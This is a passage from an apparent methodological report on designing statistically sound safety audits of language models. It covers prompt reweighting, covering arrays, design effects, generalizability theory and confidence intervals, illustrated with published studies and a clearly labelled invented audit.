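Each group's weight is its share of real responses divided by its share of the sample. The unweighted failure rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% + 0.3 × 6% = 4.0%. The weighted rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% + 0.6 × 6% = 5.2%.

The correction reduces precision because the 12 "other" prompts determine most of the result. If results vary about equally within each kind, the design effect is roughly the average squared weight, 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 1² + 0.3 × 2² = 1.45. The 40 prompts are then about as informative as 28 equally weighted prompts.

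The weights depend on whether the auditor measures traffic in tokens or requests. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that programming's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. But programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones, so if they made up exactly half of the tokens, they would have been only 20 to 25% of requests. Coding assistants make up 27% of the files that Patsakis and colleagues collected and 28% of the *AISPA* prompts. By this rough comparison, the leaked collections have too few coding assistants by tokens and slightly too many by requests. To estimate a failure rate per response, the auditor should count responses.

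OpenRouter's users may also differ from a particular developer's customers. OpenRouter's category figures come from about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. A developer's chat traffic is not a reliable substitute either. In 2025, coding made up about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's business interface and 36% on its chat site, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

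Weights go out of date as well. If coding grew from 30% to 50% of responses in the example and "other" shrank to 40%, the weighted failure rate would fall from 5.2% to 4.4% without any change in the model. An auditor comparing two audits should calculate both rates with the same weights, then report the effect of the new weights separately.

Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of prompt that the frame lacks entirely. It also assumes that, within each kind, prompts in the frame fail about as often as those outside it. Leaked prompts may not satisfy this assumption if companies that protect their prompts well are also more careful about safety.

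### What a developer could sample privately

A developer could let an auditor sample from its traffic without handing over its customers' prompts:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on what counts as one prompt and which month the sample covers.
2. The developer groups copies of the same template, labels their attributes and counts the responses under each. It sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list.
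3. The auditor supplies a random number, which the developer uses to draw 40 prompts.
4. The developer runs the auditor's items under those prompts and returns the responses, attributes and usage weights, but not the prompts.
5. The auditor reads a few of the prompts under a confidentiality agreement to check the labels.

The fingerprint stops the developer from removing an awkward prompt after the draw, but not from leaving it off the list at the start. Evaluators who work inside the company could check the list against the raw records. The developer would also see the test items, which is another reason to rotate them. Integrators might have to consent, and those with the most sensitive prompts may refuse.

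Developers can already do much of the technical work. Anthropic sampled conversations every day for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), using methods meant to protect privacy, and published aggregate results for its chat products and its interface for integrators. It did this for economic research, not for an outside auditor. An audit's sample should cover a whole month, because the report found that use varies from day to day. Personal use of Claude's chat products rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May.

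### Which prompts the EU Code covers

Regulation may open some prompts to inspection, though probably not those of integrators. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the EU AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must include "the system prompt", but the Code does not specify which one. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that signatories must supply the prompts for all of their own products that use the model, partly because safeguards can differ between products. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt had an instruction about partisan political questions that its prompt for integrators lacked.

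Chan thinks the Code probably does not require developers to give the AI Office the prompts that integrators write, because a developer cannot foresee those prompts before releasing a model and many integrators fall outside the rules for providers of such models. The first reason is weaker after release, when integrators who use the developer's own interface send the developer their prompts with every request. But if Chan is right, the AI Office would receive the prompt for a developer's own chatbot and not the one for the pharmacy chain.

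Chan also suggests that the AI Office check the prompts it receives against leaked copies, while allowing for the unreliability of leaks. Leaked collections are more useful for this than for sampling, because checking one product's prompt requires only a copy of that prompt, not a representative list.

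## What can covering arrays from software testing guarantee?

Software testers faced the auditor's problem of too many combinations to test long before language models existed. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible settings. Instead of testing them all, many testers use a covering array, a smaller set of tests. An array of strength t contains every combination of levels of any t factors at least once. The case t = 2 is called pairwise testing.

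### A pairwise table with four rows

Suppose an auditor varies three factors with two levels each. There are eight configurations, but four of them contain every pair of levels:

| Test | Language | Safety instruction | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | absent | off |
| 2 | English | present | on |
| 3 | Swahili | absent | on |
| 4 | Swahili | present | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels. The three pairs of columns give 12 combinations in total, and each test covers three of them, so no table with fewer than four tests could cover them all. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, uses the same pattern for three switches.

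Testers distinguish a fault, the underlying defect, from the failures it causes. Test 3 will reveal a fault that makes the model fail whenever it answers in Swahili with tools on, but none of the four tests will reveal the fault if it also requires the safety instruction to be present. The guarantee covers only faults that involve at most t factors. It also assumes that the fault causes a failure every time its levels occur together, and that the tester recognises the failure.

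### The interaction rule

Pairwise testing would be of little use if most faults needed five or six settings to coincide. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), checked this with 329 error reports from a NASA data system. For each report, they counted the conditions needed to trigger the failure, then compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The NIST guide adds network security software. The table gives the share of failures that a tester could trigger by setting no more than the stated number of parameters:

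| Parameters | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One or two parameters cause most failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and none in these studies needed more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Pairwise tests would still have missed 38% of the network security failures.

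The rule summarises past bugs, and the data have gaps. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions. The studies also covered only failures that someone had noticed and reported, so they might have missed a fault that needed eight conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo point out that testers can never know in advance how many conditions a system's faults require. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls four-way to six-way testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

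### How large an array must be

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that a covering array needs at least as many rows as the product of the numbers of levels in the t factors with the most levels. For n factors with v levels each, the number of rows grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Adding factors therefore adds few rows, because n enters only through the logarithm, while adding levels adds many.

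Covering many more on-off factors can take only a few extra tests. According to *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026), N pairwise tests can cover up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) such factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six tests can cover ten factors, and eight can cover 35.

Raising the strength requires many more tests. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of an Android phone app with nine settings of three to five values each, which make 172,800 configurations. Their software covered all pairs in 29 tests, all triples in 137, and all six-way combinations in 9,168. They advise testers to keep each factor to eight or ten levels at most.

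### The invented audit's array

The invented audit does not follow that advice, since it has 12 languages and 40 integrator prompts. Pairwise coverage requires testing every language with every prompt, so the array needs at least 12 × 40 = 480 of the 1,440 configurations. These are enough, because the auditor can rotate the three versions through the 480 pairs so that every language and every prompt is also tested with every version. The budget of 12,000 responses then allows 25 per configuration. Three-way coverage would require all 1,440 configurations.

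This saves less than it seems to, because 12,000 pairs of item and configuration drawn at random from the 288,000 would on average miss fewer than one of the 1,440 configurations. The array becomes useful when the auditor is limited by the number of configurations rather than the number of responses, for instance because someone has to set up each integrator's product by hand. If the auditor could set up only 480 configurations, choosing them at random would leave about 142 of the 480 pairs of language and prompt untested, while the array would cover them all.

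The auditor can shrink the array by describing prompts through their attributes. Suppose there are six domains, three kinds of safety instruction, two persona settings, two tool settings and three lengths. Together with language and version, these make 7,776 combinations, but the largest factors now have only 12 and 6 levels:

| Design | Minimum rows | Responses per row | Combinations that the array must include |
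|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real prompts, pairwise | 480 | 25 | every language with every prompt |
| Prompt attributes, pairwise | 72 | 166 | every language with every domain |
| Prompt attributes, three-way | 216 | 55 | every language with every domain and safety instruction |

Both arrays are pairwise, but the 72-row array offers a much weaker guarantee than the 480-row one. The phone company's prompt is short and has no safety instruction, persona or tools. The 72-row array pairs Swahili with each of those four levels in at least one row, but perhaps never with all four in the same row. It tests six of the 648 possible Swahili configurations, one per domain. Each pair of language and domain appears with only one of the three kinds of safety instruction, which leaves 144 of the 216 combinations of those three factors untested.

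Even a row that matches the phone company's attributes may use another firm's prompt, without the limit of forty words.

### Combinations that cannot exist

Some rows of an array may be impossible to run, for example because the oldest version of the model doesn't support tools. Deleting those rows could leave other pairs untested, because each row also contains pairs that may appear nowhere else. In one of Kuhn and colleagues' examples, two of ten tests paired a browser with operating systems that it did not run on. Deleting both would also have removed the only test of Linux with a newer network protocol. When they entered the constraint into the array generator, it produced a valid array with nine tests.

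Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest pairwise array for on-off factors is easy without constraints but NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, but auditors rarely need the exact minimum, and existing software usually finds an array that is small enough.

Deciding which combinations to forbid is a bigger problem for prompt attributes. The five attributes define 216 kinds of prompt, and 40 real prompts can belong to at most 40 of them. Many rows will therefore need a prompt that no integrator in the sample has written. The auditor can write the missing prompts, but the results will then describe invented products. The other option is to forbid the kinds missing from the sample, which makes the array larger or less regular. Forbidding a kind only because it seems unlikely is risky, since an integrator could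 soon write such a prompt.

### JHipster: checking the samples against the truth

Researchers seldom know how many faults a sample has missed. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, found out by testing every configuration of a simplified version of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. The full program has 48 options and 15 constraints, which allow 162,508 configurations. They left out some options, such as the proprietary Oracle database, held a few others constant and added one of their own, which gave 26,256 configurations to test. Building the test system took eight person-months, and running it took four nights on 80 machines.

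Of these configurations, 9,376 (35.7%) failed to compile or build. Six faults explained nearly all the failures. Five of them involved two options and one involved four, which fits the interaction rule. JHipster's developers had been testing 12 configurations they had chosen, and all 12 worked.

Halin and colleagues then checked how many of the six faults smaller samples would have found:

| Array | Configurations | Faults found | Faults found by a random sample of the same size (average) | Share of the array's configurations that failed |
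|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 8 | 2 | 2.2 | 25% |
| Pairwise | 41 | 5 | 4.5 | 34% |
| Three-way | 126 | 6 | 5.3 | 41% |
| Four-way | 374 | 6 | 5.6 | 43% |

The pairwise array found all five two-option faults, as pairwise coverage guarantees. The three-way array found the four-option fault by luck, because any array includes some combinations larger than those it is guaranteed to cover. Random samples did nearly as well on average, mainly because most of the faults affected many configurations. The array has a clearer advantage with rare faults. One fault affected only 128 configurations, about 0.5% of the total, and a random sample of 41 would include at least one of them only 18% of the time.

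The last column shows why an auditor should not report an array's raw failure rate as the model's. On average, 35.7% of the configurations in a random sample fail, the same rate as in the full set, but 43% of those in the four-way array failed. An array includes rare combinations more often than their share of the grid, and it is not weighted by how often each configuration is used.

JHipster is an easy case for covering arrays because its options are discrete and every configuration containing one of the six faulty combinations failed. Neither condition holds for most language model failures.

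### M3-Test: 2.6 million responses from four models

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) ran a similar check on four small open-weight models that answer questions about images. For each of 1,500 questions, it degraded the image in five ways, such as blur and noise, and altered the text in five ways, such as typing errors and confused characters. Each change had four strengths. Every question therefore had one clean version, 40 versions with a single change and 400 with a change to both image and text, for a total of 2.6 million responses across the four models.

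Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" to one question when the image was slightly blurred or when the text contained a few confused characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made together. The model passed all 25 tests that combined an image change and a text change at maximum strength, yet failed four milder combinations of blur and confused characters.

Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in the clean version and under all 40 single changes, 29% failed under at least one combined change. For its successor, Qwen3-VL, the figure was 26%. Each vulnerable question failed under only a few of the 400 combinations, so fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, and an average over all tests would have made both models look almost perfectly robust.

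Testing the extremes did not catch every failure. Among the questions that also passed all 25 maximum-strength tests, 14% failed elsewhere for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a heavily altered question doesn't contain all the errors of a lightly altered one and may leave a crucial word intact. An auditor who tests only the longest and shortest prompts could miss failures in between for the same reason.

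Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. For the pairwise arrays, they treated the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the text change as four factors. They built 64 such arrays and averaged the results. The maximum-first order starts with the strongest changes. The last method ranks combinations by how often they caused failures in the other three models, on different images. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found:

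| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array (average) | 53% | 57% |
| Maximum-first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays did better than random choice but worse than a simple rule of thumb. The choice of array also mattered. All 64 arrays covered every pair, but the share of vulnerable questions they found for Qwen2.5-VL ranged from 41% to 61%. A failure may require a specific type and strength of blur together with a specific type and strength of text error, and a pairwise array of 25 tests cannot include all 400 of those combinations.

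If Wan and Wang had instead treated the 20 image versions and 20 text versions as two factors, pairwise coverage would have required all 400 tests. An auditor's claim of "pairwise coverage" therefore means little without a list of the factors. The choice of factors also explains why the invented audit's row counts, 480 and 72, differ.

The learned order performed best because failures tended to recur under the same combinations in different models. But it depends on complete results for those other models, which would have taken 327,000 to 420,000 queries to collect from scratch, so the method makes sense mainly for an auditor who already has them. The evidence comes from small models giving short answers about images, and failures might overlap less between models in a safety audit of a large model.

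### Why the guarantee weakens for language models

A covering array guarantees that a combination appears in the tests. In conventional software, a test containing a combination that triggers a fault will usually reveal it, because the same input produces the same failure. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) contrast this deterministic logic with the probabilistic behaviour of learned models, and list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

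Suppose the invented model fails 5% of the time in Swahili under the phone company's prompt. The 480-row array tests that pair with 25 responses, but if each response fails independently, there is a 28% chance that all 25 will pass. With one response, as in an ordinary software test, the chance of seeing no failure is 95%. Even 25 passes therefore do not show that a combination is free of failures.

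An audit can also miss perfectly repeatable failures if they depend on the item. If the model always fails on the same ten of the 200 items in that configuration, a random choice of 25 items will miss all ten about 25% of the time, and repeating those 25 items wouldn't help. M3-Test gives some evidence that failures recur on the same items. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passes became failures. However, their models always took the most probable next word, and a product running at a higher temperature would probably be less consistent.

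One remedy is to treat the item as another factor. A pairwise array then needs at least 200 × 40 = 8,000 responses, which the budget allows. It would pair every item with every prompt and every language. But it would test the fever question under the phone company's prompt in only one language, and covering every combination of item, prompt and language would take 96,000 responses.

Prompts are also hard to divide into a few levels. Testers of conventional software divide a large range of values into a few groups, and the program should treat all the values in a group alike. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a system that admits employees between 9 am and 5 pm. Its specification treats 10:20 and 14:33 identically, so a tester needs to try only one of them. No specification requires two pharmacy prompts with the same attributes to produce the same behaviour. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also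 limit their argument to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events, so it may not apply to conversations.

It is also unclear whether the interaction rule applies to language models. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that it holds in ordinary software because programmers write simple conditions. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 94% depended on no more than two variables. A language model's behaviour doesn't come from such statements. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, notes that covering arrays assume that most failures need only a few factors, and that earlier work used the arrays to obtain varied tests, not to predict how factors combine. The assumption may still hold for some kinds of language model failure, but nobody has shown this with counts like those from NASA. The reversals in language effects when researchers changed the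 prompt are a reason for caution.

### Where arrays are still useful

Covering arrays suit the ordinary software around a model, where faults tend to be repeatable. A safety filter might not run when streaming is on, or a template might lose part of the question when memory is off. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold had a problem of this sort, as it seldom passed the answer options to the calls that needed them. With ten on-off settings, six configurations are enough to cover every on-off combination of any two settings. Running all 200 items in each configuration would take 1,200 responses, a tenth of the budget.

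Covering arrays also suit small, discrete changes to the input. In 2023, Garn, Kampel and Leithner generated pairwise sets of test sentences from a benchmark of yes-or-no questions and ran them on two early language models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* applies a related design to the order of answer options in multiple-choice questions. Relatively few tests revealed many cases in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was not robust to reordering.

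An auditor can also measure coverage without building a covering array. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that any set of tests covers some share of the t-way combinations, and that testers can calculate this share afterwards. If the invented auditor tested all 200 items in 60 configurations, the tests would cover at most 60 of the 480 pairs of language and prompt, or 12.5%. Publishing that figure would show readers what share of the pairs the audit had left out, which they couldn't tell from the number of responses alone.

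Finally, an auditor can combine an array with random sampling. The 480-row design tests each pair of language and prompt with one of the three versions. If the auditor randomly shuffles the version labels before building the array, every configuration has a one-in-three chance of selection. The array still includes every pair, and if the auditor also draws the items at random, the average failure rate across its rows is an unbiased estimate of the average across all 1,440 configurations. The auditor can then weight the results by usage to estimate the failure rate in real traffic.

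## How many configurations, items and repeats are needed?

The likely error of a randomly drawn audit depends less on the total of 12,000 responses than on how the auditor spreads them over configurations, items and judges.

### Why 12,000 responses are worth fewer

Responses from the same configuration resemble one another. If the phone company's prompt makes the model careless, the 300 responses under it will tend to be worse than average, and the last 200 will add little information to the first 100. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this resemblance as the share of total variance that comes from differences between configurations.

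If each response has variance σ², two responses from the same configuration have covariance rσ². The sum of m such responses has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that configuration's average, and averaging over k independently drawn configurations divides it by k:

Var(mean) = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part before the brackets is the variance of km independent responses, so the part inside them is the design effect. A confidence interval widens by its square root, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) explains. With r = 0.05 and a failure rate of 5%, the budget of 12,000 gives:

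| Configurations | Responses in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 300 | 15.95 | 750 | 0.80 |
| 240 | 50 | 3.45 | 3,480 | 0.37 |

Collecting more responses in the same 40 configurations would hardly help. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent responses approaches k/r, which is 800 here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for a single cluster. With r = 0.05, one configuration can never provide more information than 20 independent responses.

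At a 5% failure rate, a correlation of 0.05 means that the configurations' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, almost as large as the failure rate itself. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the correlation would be about 0.008 and the 40 configurations would be as informative as 3,400 independent responses.

Correlations in real tests can be much higher, especially when the clusters are groups of similar questions. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which made the 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, about 45 questions come from each underlying rule, and the correlation within rules is around 0.9. This makes the benchmark equivalent to about 130 independent questions and widens the margin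 of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

The correlation also depends on what the auditor measures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 rows of clustered data that were equivalent to 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. An auditor who reports both refusals and dangerous answers therefore needs a separate design effect for each.

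The formula holds if the auditor draws the configurations independently from a long list, collects equally many responses in each, and finds about the same correlation everywhere. The invented grid has only 1,440 configurations, too few to count as a long list, and a sample of 240 covers a sixth of them. For a claim about this grid alone, that raises the effective sample size from 3,480 to about 3,960 responses. The 240 configurations also aren't independent, because they share 40 integrator prompts. If the prompts cause most of the variation, the sample is much less informative about other prompts than the table suggests.

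Responses also cluster by item, because each of the 200 items appears 60 times in the audit. If differences between items account for another 10% of the variance, the 240 configurations give the same precision as about 1,280 independent responses, instead of 3,480. Adding configurations alone could never raise this above 200/0.1 = 2,000, so the auditor would need more items to exceed that limit.

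### Five components of the error

To compare such designs, the auditor can split the variance of the average failure rate by source:

Var(mean) = V_C/c + V_I/i + V_CI/p + V_R/n + V_J/j

Here V_C is the variance between configurations and V_I is the variance between items. V_CI is the variance from their interaction, such as when a question fails only under the phone company's prompt. V_R is the variance between repeats, and V_J is the variance between judges in overall strictness. The auditor divides these components, in order, by the number of configurations (c), items (i), distinct item-configuration pairs (p), responses (n) and judges (j) sampled. The formula holds for balanced designs, in which every configuration and every item appears equally often.

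A pilot can estimate the components. Suppose the auditor tests 25 items in each of 20 configurations, twice, for 1,000 responses. The invented results, in squared percentage points, are:

1. The two repeats disagree on 5.7% of pairs. Half of this share, 0.0285, estimates the repeat component, or 285 in squared points.
2. The auditor averages the two repeats for each pair and removes the overall effects of its configuration and item. The remaining variance is 260.5. Repeats account for 285/2 of it, which leaves 118 for the interaction.
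3. The configurations' averages have a variance of 34.4. Subtracting 118/25 for the interaction and 285/50 for repeats leaves 24 for configurations.
4. The items' averages have a variance of 61. Subtracting 118/20 and 285/40 leaves 48 for items.
5. Several judges label the same responses, and their overall failure rates have a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge component is therefore about 1.

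The auditor can now calculate the standard error for any way of spending 12,000 responses:

| Configurations | Items | Repeats per pair | Judges | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 240 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 240 | 200 | 5 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 240 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 240 | 200 | 1 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 240 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.72 |

Treating all 12,000 responses as independent would have given 0.2. The judge component is by far the smallest of the five, but it dominates the error because, with a single judge, the auditor divides it by one. Three judges need not cost more than one, because the auditor can split the responses among them at random. With three judges, items are the next largest source of error that the auditor can reduce, followed by configurations. If the interaction dominated, the auditor would test more distinct pairs. If repeat noise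 dominated, more responses of any kind would help.

A judge's strictness matters less when the auditor compares two configurations, because its effect cancels out if the judge is equally strict in both. A comparison between Telugu and English is still biased if the judge misses more failures in Telugu.

The pilot has only 20 configurations, so its estimate of 24 for the configuration component is imprecise. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 63, even if the true rates follow a normal distribution. The pilot is good enough for choosing between designs that differ greatly, but the auditor should recalculate the final interval from the full audit.

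### Generalizability theory and what pilots have found

This method comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the pupil. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 as generalizability theory, which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in educational measurement*, treat as one of the field's three main frameworks. The pilot is called a generalizability study, or G-study. A decision study, or D-study, uses the pilot's results to project the precision of other designs.

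Messing applied the method to the safety ratings in which judges accounted for most of the variance. The starting design used one judge and one wording of the judge's instructions. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would multiply the starting cost by 120 and cut the error by only another 5%.

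The result was different on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and so produced many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share to 70%. An auditor should therefore read some of the pilot's responses before deciding whether to add configurations, items or repeats.

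More data can make an interval less trustworthy. In a simulation with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, Messing scored samples with one judge and one prompt wording. At 2,000 pairs, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one combination.

Researchers who want to rank models often report a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the models. Gringras's scaffolding experiment had a coefficient of 0.251. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses 350,000 judgments to show that relying on a single judge limits how high this coefficient can go, because adding items cannot remove disagreement between judges about which models are better.

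The ceiling depends on the judges and the scoring method. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it was 0.60 with all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with six current ones. It rose to 0.99 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each alone, but whichever answer came first won 8.6 percentage points more often. An auditor using paired comparisons should show judges every pair in both orders.

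### A fixed benchmark or all similar questions

The error should include the item component only if the claim covers all similar items rather than just those tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls accuracy on the tested items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across all similar items "generalized accuracy". If the invented auditor makes a claim only about these 200 items, V_I drops out, and the standard error with 240 configurations and three judges falls from 0.84 to 0.68 points. Most audits need the larger figure, because few people care how a model answers 200 particular questions.

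The usual standard error, calculated across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it gives intervals that are too wide, because it includes variation in question difficulty even though the questions are fixed. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST notes in its summary that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

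The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that estimates several components at once. For the invented audit, one such model would be:

log[p/(1 − p)] = version + language + prompt effect + item effect + interaction effect

The left side is the log-odds of a failure, which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. The model has a separate coefficient for each version and language. It treats the prompt, item and interaction effects as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each type of effect varies.

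A mixed model works well with an incomplete grid. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, where many combinations had little data. Partial pooling moves the estimates for such combinations towards the average. This usually improves accuracy, but it can make a disastrous prompt look ordinary if the auditor has only eight responses under it, so the auditor should also publish the raw counts. In NIST's comparison, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions.

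The variance components can also differ between tests with the same average score. The models scored about 83% on reasoning questions about tables of penguins and on questions about logical fallacies. They answered each penguin question more consistently across repeats, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to another. Repeating questions would therefore improve precision more for the fallacy set, while adding new questions would improve it more for the penguin set.

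### When repeats are worth buying

For an average over all similar items, a new item is nearly always worth more than a repeat at the same price. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give the variance for n items with k repeats each, where μ is the average success rate and V the variance between items:

Var(mean) = (μ − μ² − V)/(nk) + V/n

Repeating questions reduces only the error from variation in the model's answers to the same question, while adding new questions also reduces the error from which questions were chosen. On a reasoning test of 756 questions, a small Llama model's score had a standard error of 1.65 points with one answer per question and 1.00 with fifty. Asking fifty times as many questions once each would have reduced it to about 0.23.

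Messing's results on MMLU are consistent with this. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the allocation based on the pilot, which used new questions until none were left and then new wordings.

Wang finds repeats more useful, because he compares pairs of models on the same questions. In such comparisons, the models' randomness usually causes more error than the sampling of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it typically contributed at least twice as much standard error. The balance depends on temperature. On a test of code reasoning, randomness was the larger source of error at a temperature of 0.8, but differences between questions were larger at 0.2. Wang's data only measure whether answers are correct, so the pattern may not hold for safety failures.

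Repeats are worthwhile when an auditor compares two versions on a fixed set of items, when new items take a lot of work to produce (such as hand-translated questions or agent tasks that need days to build), or when the result for a single item matters in itself.

Larsen studied how well one response classifies a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% and ten 97.8%. At temperature zero, one response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature one. But a majority label is a poor target for a safety audit, because a model that gives dangerous instructions in 3 of 20 responses is labelled as refusing even though it fails 15% of the time. To estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points, the auditor would need roughly 50 repeats of the request.

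Repeats are also uninformative unless the judge produces a new answer each time. In Anand's study, a gateway between the researcher and the judges stored earlier answers and initially returned copies for 99.8% of repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Repeats are similarly misleading when a judge always gives the same label under one wording of its instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends varying the wording instead, though its simulations suggest that three wordings give only an imprecise estimate.

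### Which factors are fixed and which are random

A factor is fixed if the auditor wants results for exactly the levels tested, and random if those levels represent a larger set. The three versions are fixed because people want to know how each one behaves, the auditor tests all three, and the next version will not be a random draw from the same list. The 40 integrator prompts are random if the auditor drew them from a longer list and wants to make a claim about that list.

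Suppose the model fails 5% of the time on average, the auditor collects 300 responses under each of the 40 prompts, and the true rates under the prompts have a standard deviation of 4 points. Leaving the other components aside, the two treatments give:

| Treatment of prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.20 | 4.6% to 5.4% | These 40 prompts |
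| Random | 0.66 | 3.7% to 6.3% | The list from which the auditor drew them |

Both rows use the same data and give the same estimate. If the auditor had picked the 40 prompts by hand, choosing "random" in the software would widen the interval but would not make the prompts representative.

Even a cautious auditor would be mistaken to treat the versions as random. If three versions failed 4%, 5% and 6% of the time, the interval for an imagined population of versions would be 5% plus or minus 2.5 points, because three values are too few to estimate reliably how much versions vary. Reporting the three rates separately is more useful.

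The same factor can be fixed in one study and random in another. Messing treats judge models as fixed, since evaluators choose them deliberately. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate school lessons and treated the models as random, because their question was about language models in general. Model choice and prompting together accounted for only 15% of the error in predicting how much pupils learned. Most of the error was common to all the models, so switching models would not have helped much.

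Whether intervals allow for other tasks and scaffolds can change which models a ranking separates. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 89-task test for agents, reports intervals that allow only for reruns of the same tasks, and these separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also allowed for other tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. These wider intervals are too cautious if the results only need to apply to a fixed set of tasks, scaffolds or judges. In Messing's simulations, nominal 95% intervals that allowed for new judges contained the result for a fixed panel of judges 99 to 100% of the time.

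### Small samples

The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors assumes a normal distribution, which fits badly when failures are few. One failure in 50 responses gives an interval of −1.9% to 5.9%, and no failures gives an interval of zero width. Wang cites a 2025 paper by Sam Bowyer and colleagues that advises against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. He adds, however, that with 100 questions the errors matter only in the tails.

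Two older methods work better for independent responses. The Wilson interval contains every candidate failure rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. For one failure in 50, it runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary. With no failures in 50, its one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.8%.

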